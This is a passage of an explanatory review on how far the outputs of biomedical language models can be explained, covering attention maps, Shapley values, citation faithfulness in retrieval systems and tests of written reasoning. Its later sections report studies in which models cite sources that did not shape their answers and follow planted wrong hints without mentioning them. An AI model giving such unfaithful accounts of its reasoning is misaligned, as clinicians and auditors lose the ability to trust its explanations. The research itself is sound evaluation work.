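# Interpretability of large language models used in biomedicine: what can and cannot yet be explained

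## Biomedical language models and what explaining them means

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms a person can check, how a model arrives at its outputs. A biomedical language model is a language model that developers have trained on or adapted to medical text, patient records or biological sequences, or that people use for such material. A general-purpose chatbot therefore counts once a doctor gives it a patient's history. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) also defines "medical" models by what people use them for.

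Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a biomedical language model until its outputs are good. Nobody writes the model's medical rules by hand, and the numbers aren't labeled, so having the complete model doesn't mean having an explanation of it.

### Three kinds of model

An encoder classifies text by processing a whole passage at once and turning it into numbers, from which a small final layer predicts a label. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBERT*, started from BERT, a general encoder trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They trained it further on hospital notes, mainly by having it predict hidden words, and then trained it for one task, estimating the chance that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days. Encoders are old by the standards of the field, but they still suit much of the work done on hospital text. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*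 (2026) covers versions of ClinicalBERT that mark which words in a record identify a person. Elvas and Carvalho (2026), in *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, report from the literature that medical encoders consistently beat general-purpose generative models at picking out clinical terms, especially where the exact start and end of the term matter.

Generative models write text one piece at a time, so they can answer questions. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for US clinicians, runs on such models. In October 2026 Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* described how about 950,000 clinicians had used it. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The study measured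 use, not whether the answers were right, and three of its authors come from OpenEvidence, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out. The same essay notes that the share of questions clinicians asked about fields other than their own ranged from 35% in some specialties to 88% in emergency medicine. Readers are least likely to notice that a fluent explanation is wrong when the subject is outside their own field.

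Sequence models treat a protein or a stretch of DNA as text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the roughly 20 common ones serve as a very small vocabulary. *Language model and its interpretability in biomedicine* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives ESM-1b as an example of a protein model. Biologists use such models to predict a protein's structure and the effect of a mutation, and they use DNA models to locate features such as promoters, where a cell starts copying a gene. Explanation serves a different purpose here, because often no human expert knows the right reasoning beforehand.

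### From a clinical note to a probability

All of these models are transformers, a network design that works roughly as follows. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In ClinicalBERT, this vector has 768 entries and starts as the sum of three vectors that represent the token itself, its position and the passage it belongs to.

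The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the vector it received, so each token has a single running total from the first layer to the last. (BERT also rescales the total after each addition.) Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they can measure or change it at any layer.

Inside a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then works on each token's vector separately. For attention, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned sets of weights, which yields a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another token's key decides how much of the other token's value flows across:

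Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the phrase "no evidence of pneumonia", attention can carry information from "no" to "pneumonia". Each token in an encoder can draw on the text before and after it, while a token in a generative model can draw only on what came before.

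Activations are all the numbers the model computes while processing an input, including the residual stream. They change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training.

After its last layer, ClinicalBERT takes the final vector h of a marker placed before the text and computes P(readmission) = σ(Wh), where W is another set of learned weights and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A generative model instead gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "Hyperglycemia affects people who have", the token "diabetes" should get a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Developers can also use a generative model as a classifier. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes generative models that learn to produce a patient's outcome label as the next token. Because the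 software often picks tokens with some randomness, the same question can get two different answers, and an explanation of one may not fit the other.

Real systems also have steps outside the network. A patient's notes usually overrun ClinicalBERT's input limit, so Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath cut them into n pieces, score each piece and combine the highest score with the average:

P = (P_max + P_mean · n/c) / (1 + n/c)

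The constant c sets how quickly the average score outweighs the maximum as the notes get longer. For example, if c = 2 and four pieces score 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, the patient's risk is (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) / 3 = 0.4. Even a complete explanation of how the network scored the first piece would not explain the 0.4, because that also depends on the other three scores and on how the scores are combined.

### MIMIC, AUROC and MedQA

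Much of the research on clinical notes relies on MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a collection of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. ClinicalBERT was trained on the MIMIC-III version, which covers 58,976 admissions of 38,597 patients between 2001 and 2012 and includes about two million notes. MIMIC is popular because outside researchers can get access to it, but it reflects the habits of one hospital's intensive care units some years ago. An explanation that is accurate on MIMIC may partly describe those habits.

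After the ClinicalBERT team removed newborns and patients who died in hospital, 2,963 admissions in their data led to a readmission and 42,358 did not. A program that always answered "no readmission" would be right 93% of the time but useless, because it would miss every readmission. Researchers therefore prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients who were readmitted had scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who were not had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.8 is higher than all three of those scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged even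 though the probabilities are different. Lyu and colleagues list ClinicalBERT's AUROC for readmission as 0.714.

MedQA tests medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. Its test set has 1,273 questions, according to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). *From Small to Large* (2026) puts the best score on the US licensing questions at 60.2% in 2022 and 94.7% in 2026, and *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports 100% for a model called Darwin. MedQA is therefore of little further use for evaluating the best models. PubMedQA, which draws its questions from research abstracts, is still useful because the best score in *From Small to Large* rose only from 81.2% in 2023 to 81.6%.

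Exam scores are also a poor guide to how well models make hospital predictions. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on five tasks from the records of NYU Langone Health, including predicting readmission, death in hospital and length of stay. GPT-4o, with no training on the tasks, averaged an AUROC of 0.595. The team's far smaller model, Lang1-1B, averaged 0.852 after training on the hospital's notes and then on labelled examples of each task. Several models from the MedQA leaderboard also did badly. GPT-4o is an old model and the gap may have narrowed, but a MedQA score is still not a sound basis for predicting performance on a ward.

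None of these numbers shows how a model reached its answer. Sim and Chen distinguish the reasoning outcome (the conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (how the model gets there), and they found very few medical studies that examine reasoning behaviour.

### True of the model, convincing, or medically right

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the output. It is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful.

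Suppose a model recommends admitting a patient with pneumonia and cites low oxygen and old age, reasons most doctors would accept. A tester then deletes the oxygen reading and changes the age to 30, and the recommendation stays the same, but deleting the name of the intensive care unit from the top of the note reverses it. The model's explanation was medically sound but did not describe what the model relied on. If a different tool reports that the recommendation depends on the unit's name, that explanation is faithful to the model. It is worthless as medicine, but a hospital deciding whether to install the model would want to see it rather than the first one.

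The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) gives as an example of a "faithfulness metric" a test of whether a model's explanation for choosing a blood pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. That test measures medical correctness rather than faithfulness. A model could recite the guideline even if it picked the drug because its name was the most common one in the training text. Correctness also differs from plausibility, since wrong explanations often convince people. And an explanation could be both faithful and correct without improving a doctor's decisions; only an experiment on doctors can settle whether it does. Evidence that an explanation is faithful, medically correct or useful for decisions is therefore not evidence that it has either of the other two properties.

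Lyu and colleagues suggest some checks on faithfulness, including whether the explanation method agrees with the original model, whether changing the inputs marked as important would change the prediction, and whether repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation. A method can pass the last check and still be wrong if it makes the same mistake each time. They also argue that an explanation that matched a model on every possible input would be at least as complex as the model itself. This seems too strong, because a large network can compute something simple. But the concern is reasonable for a model that answers questions across all of medicine, and anyone who receives a two-line explanation should assume that it leaves things out.

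Most explanations in medicine concern a single output, such as why a patient got a score of 0.4. Explaining a model means saying what it does across patients, for example that it relies on the unit's name wherever the name appears. Even many explanations of single outputs don't explain the model, because the next patient may trigger behavior that none of them covered. *From explainable to interpretable deep learning for natural language processing in healthcare* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 37 explained single outputs and 5 explained the model's overall process. Only 3 of the 42 included a dedicated evaluation of the explanations.

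It also matters whether the evidence shows a correlation or a cause. Say a model's readmission scores tend to be high when a note mentions furosemide, a drug for fluid build-up. The model may be responding to "heart failure", which appears in the same notes. To show that the drug's name drives the score, someone has to change the name, keep the rest of the note fixed and check whether the score changes. Lyu and colleagues say that interventions of this sort capture causes, but they acknowledge that the edited note has to stay coherent and differ only in the intended respect, and that the most reliable way to produce one is still by hand. Such a test also only identifies causes inside the model. Deleting "furosemide" from the note might lower the predicted risk, even though taking the patient off the drug might well raise the real risk.

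### Who wants an explanation

A developer looking for faults most needs an explanation to be faithful, and will accept one that is full of numbers and hard to read. A doctor checking advice about one patient has only a few minutes, so a link to the relevant trial may help more than any account of the network, provided the trial supports the advice. Mesinovic and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation suited to a machine learning expert may be no use to a nurse or a regulator.

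Patients need an explanation when they want to contest a decision, such as a refused insurance claim. It should give the actual grounds for the decision in plain words and, ideally, what would have changed the result. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is especially harmful here because the patient will argue against the wrong reason in the appeal. Regulators mostly need to know where the model as a whole fails, for which groups, and whether it relies on information it shouldn't. What the law requires anyone to explain is a separate question. Biologists may have no decision to check. If a protein model predicts well, it may have learned a regularity that biologists have not yet described, and the explanation is then a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

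In practice, work on explanation has focused mostly on engineers. Lyu and colleagues found that deployed explanation methods mainly helped engineers debug models, and that developers tended to trust the methods too much, since a good picture can persuade people even when it doesn't explain the system's behaviour.

### What researchers had tried by 2022

The review by Lyu and colleagues covers papers from January 2015 to December 2022. The search ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the models it covers are mostly encoders. Its main table lists 84 studies and gives an interpretability technique for only 18 of them. Of those 18, 16 used attention, either as raw weights or as a visualization of them. Attention weights are appealing because the model already computes them and they look like a record of what it focused on, but researchers dispute whether they explain the output.

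The review's other main headings are SHAP and visualisation. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It treats the inputs as players and gives each a share of the prediction according to what it adds across the possible combinations of the others. Twenty words have about a million combinations, so software has to approximate the shares. Lyu and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence that these approximations are as faithful as the exact values are in theory. They also doubt that additive shares, an idea from economics, mean much for clinical inputs as different as a lab result and a diagnosis. Visualisation mostly displays scores from another method, for instance as a heatmap over the words of a note, so any flaws in the scores remain.

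Lyu and colleagues say in their review that people understand so little about how these models work, when they fail and what they can do partly because the models have emergent properties. These are behaviours that nobody designed or specifically trained, and that nobody predicted from smaller models or the training data. The review does not test this claim.

### What closed weights rule out

The methods an investigator can use depend on access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its parameters, but a closed model can be studied only through its outputs. *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini as closed models of undisclosed size.

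*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts interpretability methods into behavioural ones, which compare inputs with outputs; concept-based ones, which train simple classifiers called probes to find recognisable concepts in the model's internal states; and mechanistic ones, which try to reconstruct the circuits that cause the behaviour. Outsiders studying a closed model are mostly limited to behavioural methods. They can reword a case, delete a symptom, change the patient's sex or ask the model for its reasons, but they can't read its activations or attention weights, or alter its internals to see what changes. Even the output probabilities may be unavailable. To compute an AUROC for GPT-4o, Jiang and colleagues had to approximate its probabilities by sampling answers.

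Research on internals happens on open models. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, examined eleven models, all of them open, and found internal representations of clinical concepts in each. Open models can now perform well, at least on exams. In *OpenMedEval*, a benchmark of 172 open models, the best reach up to 97% on US licensing questions. But a result about one model's internals may not hold for another's, and the model a clinician consults may well be closed. The developer of a closed model can run any internal test on it, but hospitals, patients and independent researchers have to take the developer's word for the results. The developer can also replace the model without changing its name, which makes earlier audits out of date.

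Open-weight models often come without their training data, so an investigator may find what a model does with a phrase and still not know which training documents led to that behavior. A hospital that trains its own model avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues list among Lang1's advantages that patient data never leaves the institution and that the model's internals remain auditable. Training the one-billion-parameter version took about 30 days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly $180,000 at cloud prices, which is affordable for a large health system but not for a small clinic.

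## Highlighted words and cited sources

The usual explanation for how a language model classified a patient's note is a copy of the note with some words highlighted, while for a written answer it is a list of sources. Highlighted words are supposed to have affected the output. Cited sources are supposed to support the answer, which they can do without having affected it.

### ClinicalBERT's attention maps

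Highlighting words requires an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The simplest candidates are the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others.

ClinicalBERT, which predicts readmission from hospital notes, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. Each head calculates attention separately with its own learned weights, so every text produces 144 attention maps. Huang and colleagues published one of these maps, for a sentence about a man with "acute chronic diastolic heart failure" and sepsis. In that map, "acute" and "chronic" had high attention weights whichever word was the query. The team took a high attention weight between two tokens to mean that their interaction predicts readmission.

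This map is weak evidence about the model, though most doctors would find it plausible because chronic illness does bring people back to hospital. A token's effect on the output depends on its attention weight, what its value vector contains and what later layers do with it, so the weight on "chronic" can't show whether the word raised or lowered the predicted risk. From the second layer on, the vector at "chronic" also carries information from the rest of the sentence. The team didn't report the obvious check, which is to delete "chronic" and see whether the score drops.

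### Gradients and Shapley values

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. Unlike an attention weight, it takes account of everything between the input and the output, but it only describes the effect of tiny changes. When a model's output is already close to 1, such changes barely affect it, so even the word that contributed most to that output can have a gradient near zero.

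Integrated gradients get around this by starting from a blank input x′, moving in small steps to the real input x, and adding up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

Here f is the model's output and t runs from 0 (the blank) to 1 (the real note). A token's score is the sum over the entries of its vector, and the scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′). The scores therefore depend on which blank the investigator chooses.

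Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, come from switching pieces of the input on and off. With n pieces forming the set N, and v(S) for the model's output when only the pieces in S are present, piece i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every S ⊆ N that leaves out i.

This is the average amount that piece i adds over all the orders in which the pieces could arrive.

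Suppose a readmission model outputs 0.10 for a note with neither of two phrases, 0.30 with only phrase A ("heart failure"), 0.20 with only phrase B ("lives alone") and 0.70 with both. Adding A first raises the output by 0.20, and adding it after B raises the output by 0.50, so A's share is the average, 0.35. Adding B first raises the output by 0.10, and adding it after A raises the output by 0.40, so B's share is 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

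Someone who sees only 0.35 and 0.25 can't tell that half of this rise comes from the combination. Separately, the phrases add 0.20 and 0.10, which leaves 0.30 that appears only when both are present, and the formula gives each phrase half of it. A model with no interaction at all can produce the same shares:

| | Model with interaction | Model without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0.10 | 0.10 |
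| A only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Both phrases | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A doctor who takes "A contributed 0.35" literally will expect the risk to fall from 0.70 to 0.35 without A, but in the model with interaction it falls to 0.20. A discharge planner would also want to know that, in the model, heart failure is much riskier for a patient who lives alone. Software can compute separate scores for pairs of tokens, but a 500-token note has 124,750 pairs, too many for anyone to review.

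Absence is also harder to define for words than for players in a game. The software has to delete the words or replace them with a mask, and either way the model processes text unlike its training data.

### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the popular practice of using attention maps as explanations. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer before the output. Two of their tasks used MIMIC discharge summaries, one to recognise whether a patient had a diabetes code and the other to distinguish chronic from acute anemia.

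They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were between 0.38 and 0.47 on the hospital tasks. Attention agreed about as well with a ranking based on how much the output changed when each word was left out. Agreement between attention and gradients was much higher, 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia, in a simple network that processed each word separately. This suggests that attention becomes a worse guide once the vectors mix information from different words, as happens in every layer of a transformer.

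Jain and Wallace also kept the trained network fixed and swapped in different attention weights. For a negative movie review, the original attention map highlighted "waste". They constructed another that highlighted "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. They argued that if two incompatible maps yield the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but rejected the argument based on swapping attention maps, because the network learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, and a map substituted afterwards is not one the model would have produced. They also said that attention might offer *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

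Their own tests gave mixed results. They first made the weights equal for every word to test whether attention mattered at all. It hardly did on news articles, so a map of the weights could explain little about those predictions. On the diabetes task, F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the original weights to a simpler network that processed words one at a time. It scored 0.753 on diabetes, against 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently carried real information about which words mattered. On anemia, though, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931), which weakens the case for treating the original map as special.

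The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports an unsuccessful attempt to extend the search for alternative maps to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Much of this dispute is about what "explanation" should mean. For practical purposes, Jain and Wallace are right that nobody should assume an attention map is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter are also right that a map can be informative about a particular model on a particular task, but this has to be shown case by case. Researchers still use the maps. In 2026, *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* averaged the attention heads in the last layer of a LLaMA-3 model and displayed the 30 phrase pairs with the most attention. Averaging makes the map easier to read but blends heads that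 may do quite different things.

### Deletion tests, and GPT-4o as an explainer

The usual way to compare highlights on a given model is to remove the highest-scoring words and measure how far the output falls. One version is the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/K) Σ [ P(x) − P(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ], for i from 1 to K

P(x) is the original probability and x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the text without its i top-ranked words. In the readmission example, removing A and then B gives drops of 0.50 and 0.60, which average 0.55. Removing B first gives drops of 0.40 and 0.60, which average 0.50, so the better ranking gets the higher score.

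Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (*JMIR Medical Informatics*) to find out whether GPT-4o could replace the standard attribution methods for explaining a classifier. They had trained the classifier, a version of the biomedical encoder BioLinkBERT, to judge whether clinical studies were methodologically rigorous. For the test, they picked 200 studies spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities, so many were hard cases. The classifier was right on 70.5% of the 200.

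GPT-4o could call a function that masked chosen tokens and returned the classifier's new output. It masked each token individually, then ran ten rounds of 10 to 30 combinations of its own choice and assigned each token a score. It received only the tokens' position numbers in one set-up, and also the tokens themselves and the criteria for rigor in the other. The team adapted AOPC so that masking words with negative scores should raise the probability.

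| Method | AOPC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 (0.200–0.244) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 (0.202–0.247) |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 (0.012–0.038) |
| GPT-4o, with the tokens | 0.029 (0.014–0.043) |

GPT-4o did badly even though it had the result of masking each token. Just listing those results would have given an ordinary leave-one-out explanation. SHAP, which groups tokens together, needed only 86 maskings for a text of 512 tokens. GPT-4o scored "pilot" as evidence of rigor, contrary to the human criteria and to both standard methods. Masking the words it had marked as counting against rigor lowered the probability of rigor on average, when it should have raised it, and reversing the sign of every score didn't help. Each explanation cost about a dollar. The team used one prompting strategy and a model from November 2024, so newer models may well do better, but a chatbot's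 list of "important words" needs testing like any other attribution.

SHAP and integrated gradients had almost the same AOPC, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.367, so two methods can do equally well on a deletion test and still highlight rather different words. The test can also miss important words when a note repeats the same information. If a note contains both "heart failure" and "CHF", deleting either may not change the prediction, even though the model relies on having one of them. Integrated gradients used an empty text as its baseline, and the classifier gave that text an 11.7% chance of being rigorous, while 41.5% of the sample was. Zhou and colleagues warn that this may inflate the scores of words that favour rigor.

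### Several paragraphs instead of one number

All of these methods need a single number to explain, which a classifier provides. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines a local explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model near one input, and it treats the model's output as one token, the most probable. But an answer about a patient's treatment may have 300 tokens. If the patient's record has 1,000 tokens, scoring the influence of each one on every token of the answer produces 300,000 scores, not counting the influence of the answer's earlier tokens on its later ones.

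Adding up the scores doesn't solve this. The next token depends heavily on grammar and phrasing, so a total for the whole answer mixes the reasons for recommending metformin with the reasons for writing "the". The same recommendation can also be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. Attribution works better when the investigator asks a narrower question, such as why the model gave "admit" a higher probability than "discharge" at one point in the text. That can be useful, but it leaves the rest of the answer unexplained. Gradients are also unavailable for closed models.

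### How an answer gets its citations

Systems that write long answers therefore tend to offer sources instead. Most use retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the common set-up. Software divides the source texts into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector. It then turns the question into a vector, finds the closest chunks and adds them to the prompt. The model writes its answer from this prompt. Hospitals can update the documents without retraining the model, and readers get sources they can check.

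Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, so their citations can't show where the answer came from. If a system retrieves sources first, its citations might show this, but that isn't guaranteed. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree, and the reader sees the same citation as if the answer had come from that page. They call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations.

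Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. The model they tested, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still available. This happened with 9% to 15% of the cited claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search and answer correctly did no better overall. The true rate of post-rationalization could be higher, since a citation that did not change may also have been chosen to fit an answer the model had already reached.

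Neither experiment was medical, but *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) includes a similar check. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for instance between a drug and a condition in which it is dangerous. The model answered from a packet of such links and cited them, and all 85 of its citations were to links in the packet. When the researchers removed the link that decided the answer, the model cited another link in 48 of 57 cases and cited none in the other 9. Checking that the cited links were in the packet would not have caught this. According to *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026), most benchmarks in this area test only whether the model's final answer changed, not whether the model used the graph.

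### Checking support claim by claim

A clinician may not care whether a citation is faithful, as long as the source backs the advice. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for this patient and decision. An auditor checks support by splitting the answer into individual claims, finding the passage cited for each, and having a person or a second model judge whether the passage backs the whole claim.

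SourceCheckup, an automated audit from 2025, checked whether the web sources cited in medical answers supported them. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least half of the responses in that audit were not fully supported. Responses could lack full support even when their links were valid or the model used retrieval.

In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models 222 synthetic questions and the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked the quotations, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims. Its judgments agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70.

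| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported once a judge searched the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claims typically failed because they included a detail that the quotation didn't cover. One answer recommended aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but the quoted passage gave the dose and not the week. Other claims overstated the strength of a recommendation or extended it to more patients. Outright contradictions were very rare. As the last column shows, the missing evidence was often in the sections the model had received, so much of the better models' problem was choosing the right quotations. This is less alarming than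 inventing claims, but a doctor who checks only the quotation still can't confirm when to start aspirin. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fully supported claim can be clinically wrong, for instance if the guideline is out of date.

These were favourable conditions, because the guidelines contained the answers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave research agents unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the papers the agents cited existed, but two AI judges who saw only titles and abstracts found that 15.9% and 10.6% of these real citations, respectively, did not support the claim. The figures were 13.1% and 7.6% for DeepSeek-V4, and 56.7% and 64.9% for GLM-5.1, though the latter came from only 97 citations. Some of the papers may have contained the evidence in their full text.

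### Rule traces from a knowledge graph

A program that follows explicit rules can record which rules it applied. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes such a program for dengue, malaria and influenza. It applies rules to disease scores from a separate knowledge-graph system. For example, it recommends an NS1 test (a blood test for dengue) if the patient has not had one, the missing result matters for the diagnosis, and the policy list permits the test. The program records the premises, the rule, the conclusion and the reason in a trace.

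An inspector can use this record to rerun the decision, which a citation does not allow. Das and colleagues changed the program to treat partly recorded evidence as missing, and the recommendations changed in 20 of 90 traces. Ten patients with suspected dengue lost an urgent review because their thickened blood, a warning sign, no longer counted as observed. Replaying the rules reproduced every change.

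Their audit covered 33,867 traces from 11,289 patients. Of 1.7 million entries recording what had been measured, 99.29% were consistent, and a checking program caught all 450 errors that the team planted in a smaller sample. The authors claim auditability on this basis and say that clinical correctness needs separate evaluation. These checks would not catch a medically wrong rule, and clinicians reviewed only the recommendation policy. The traces are also partial, because they list at most eight findings at some steps and take the disease scores as given.

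The evaluation did not use a language model. Das and colleagues leave using one to turn the traces into prose for future work. Its sentences would then need to be checked against the trace, as cited answers need to be checked against their sources.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

When a model answers from memory, the answer comes from its training documents. The ideal way to test a document's effect would be to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changes, but retraining costs too much to repeat for millions of documents. Influence methods use gradients to estimate the result of retraining, but for large networks the estimates are rough and expensive to verify. Two training runs on the same documents can also produce different answers, which makes the effect of any one document hard to isolate.

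Repetition also makes it hard to trace a fact to any one training text. Thousands of texts state that metformin treats type 2 diabetes, and the model learned the fact from them collectively, so removing any one of them would probably change nothing. Searching the training data for passages that resemble the answer takes much less computation than testing the effect of removing texts, but it is possible only where the data are available. Even then, the model may not have learned the answer from a matching passage, just as a retrieved page can agree with an answer that came from memory.

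## Written reasoning and whether it is faithful

A user can ask a model why it gave an answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before or alongside its answer. Some models write one only when the prompt tells them to think step by step. Reasoning models learn in training to write a long one before they answer, which researchers call the trace. The companies behind the leading closed models withhold the full trace, so users see only the response that follows it.

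One advantage of written reasoning over highlighted words and citations is that it can be part of the computation. Every token the model writes is added to its input, so an early step can affect everything after it. But the question stays in the input too, and the model may already favour one answer before it writes the first step.

People claim that writing a chain of thought improves the answer, that its content is medically right, and that it reports what caused the answer. One of these claims can be true when another is false. In the earlier pneumonia example, the model gave sound medical reasons that had no effect on its recommendation. Better accuracy also doesn't prove that the content matters. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models do better on some tasks when they can write meaningless filler such as dots, which suggests that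 part of the benefit comes from the extra computation.

Expert readers can judge the medical content of a model's written reasoning, often with a scoring rubric, but rubrics don't establish what caused the answer. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) call faithfulness the weakest dimension of current evaluation.

### Deleting steps, planting hints, changing facts

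An investigator can test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by deleting a step, cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then having the model continue from the edited version. If the answer rarely changes, it probably didn't depend on the text.

Investigators can also test faithfulness by planting a hint. They add a line such as "the correct answer is B" to the question, check whether the model switches to B, and then look for any mention of the hint in the reasoning. This test is useful because the investigators know one real cause of the answer.

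The investigator can also change a clinical fact in the question, for instance from "reports fever" to "does not report fever", and see whether the reasoning and the answer reflect the change.

### GPT-5, Claude and Gemini on 100 exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Many patients and doctors were using these models at the time, though newer ones have since replaced all three.

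In the first experiment, each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The team replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked again. In another experiment, they added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
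|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before redaction | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Redactions that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Redactions that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Redactions that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Chose the option in a wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

When the hint was correct, all three models followed it at least 99% of the time and never mentioned it. The team also tried a subtler cue, placing three worked examples, all with B as the right answer, before the question. This had almost no effect, and the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time when it was wrong. Older models were easier to mislead this way. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which such cues cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%.

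Finally, the models answered 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them.

| Average rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
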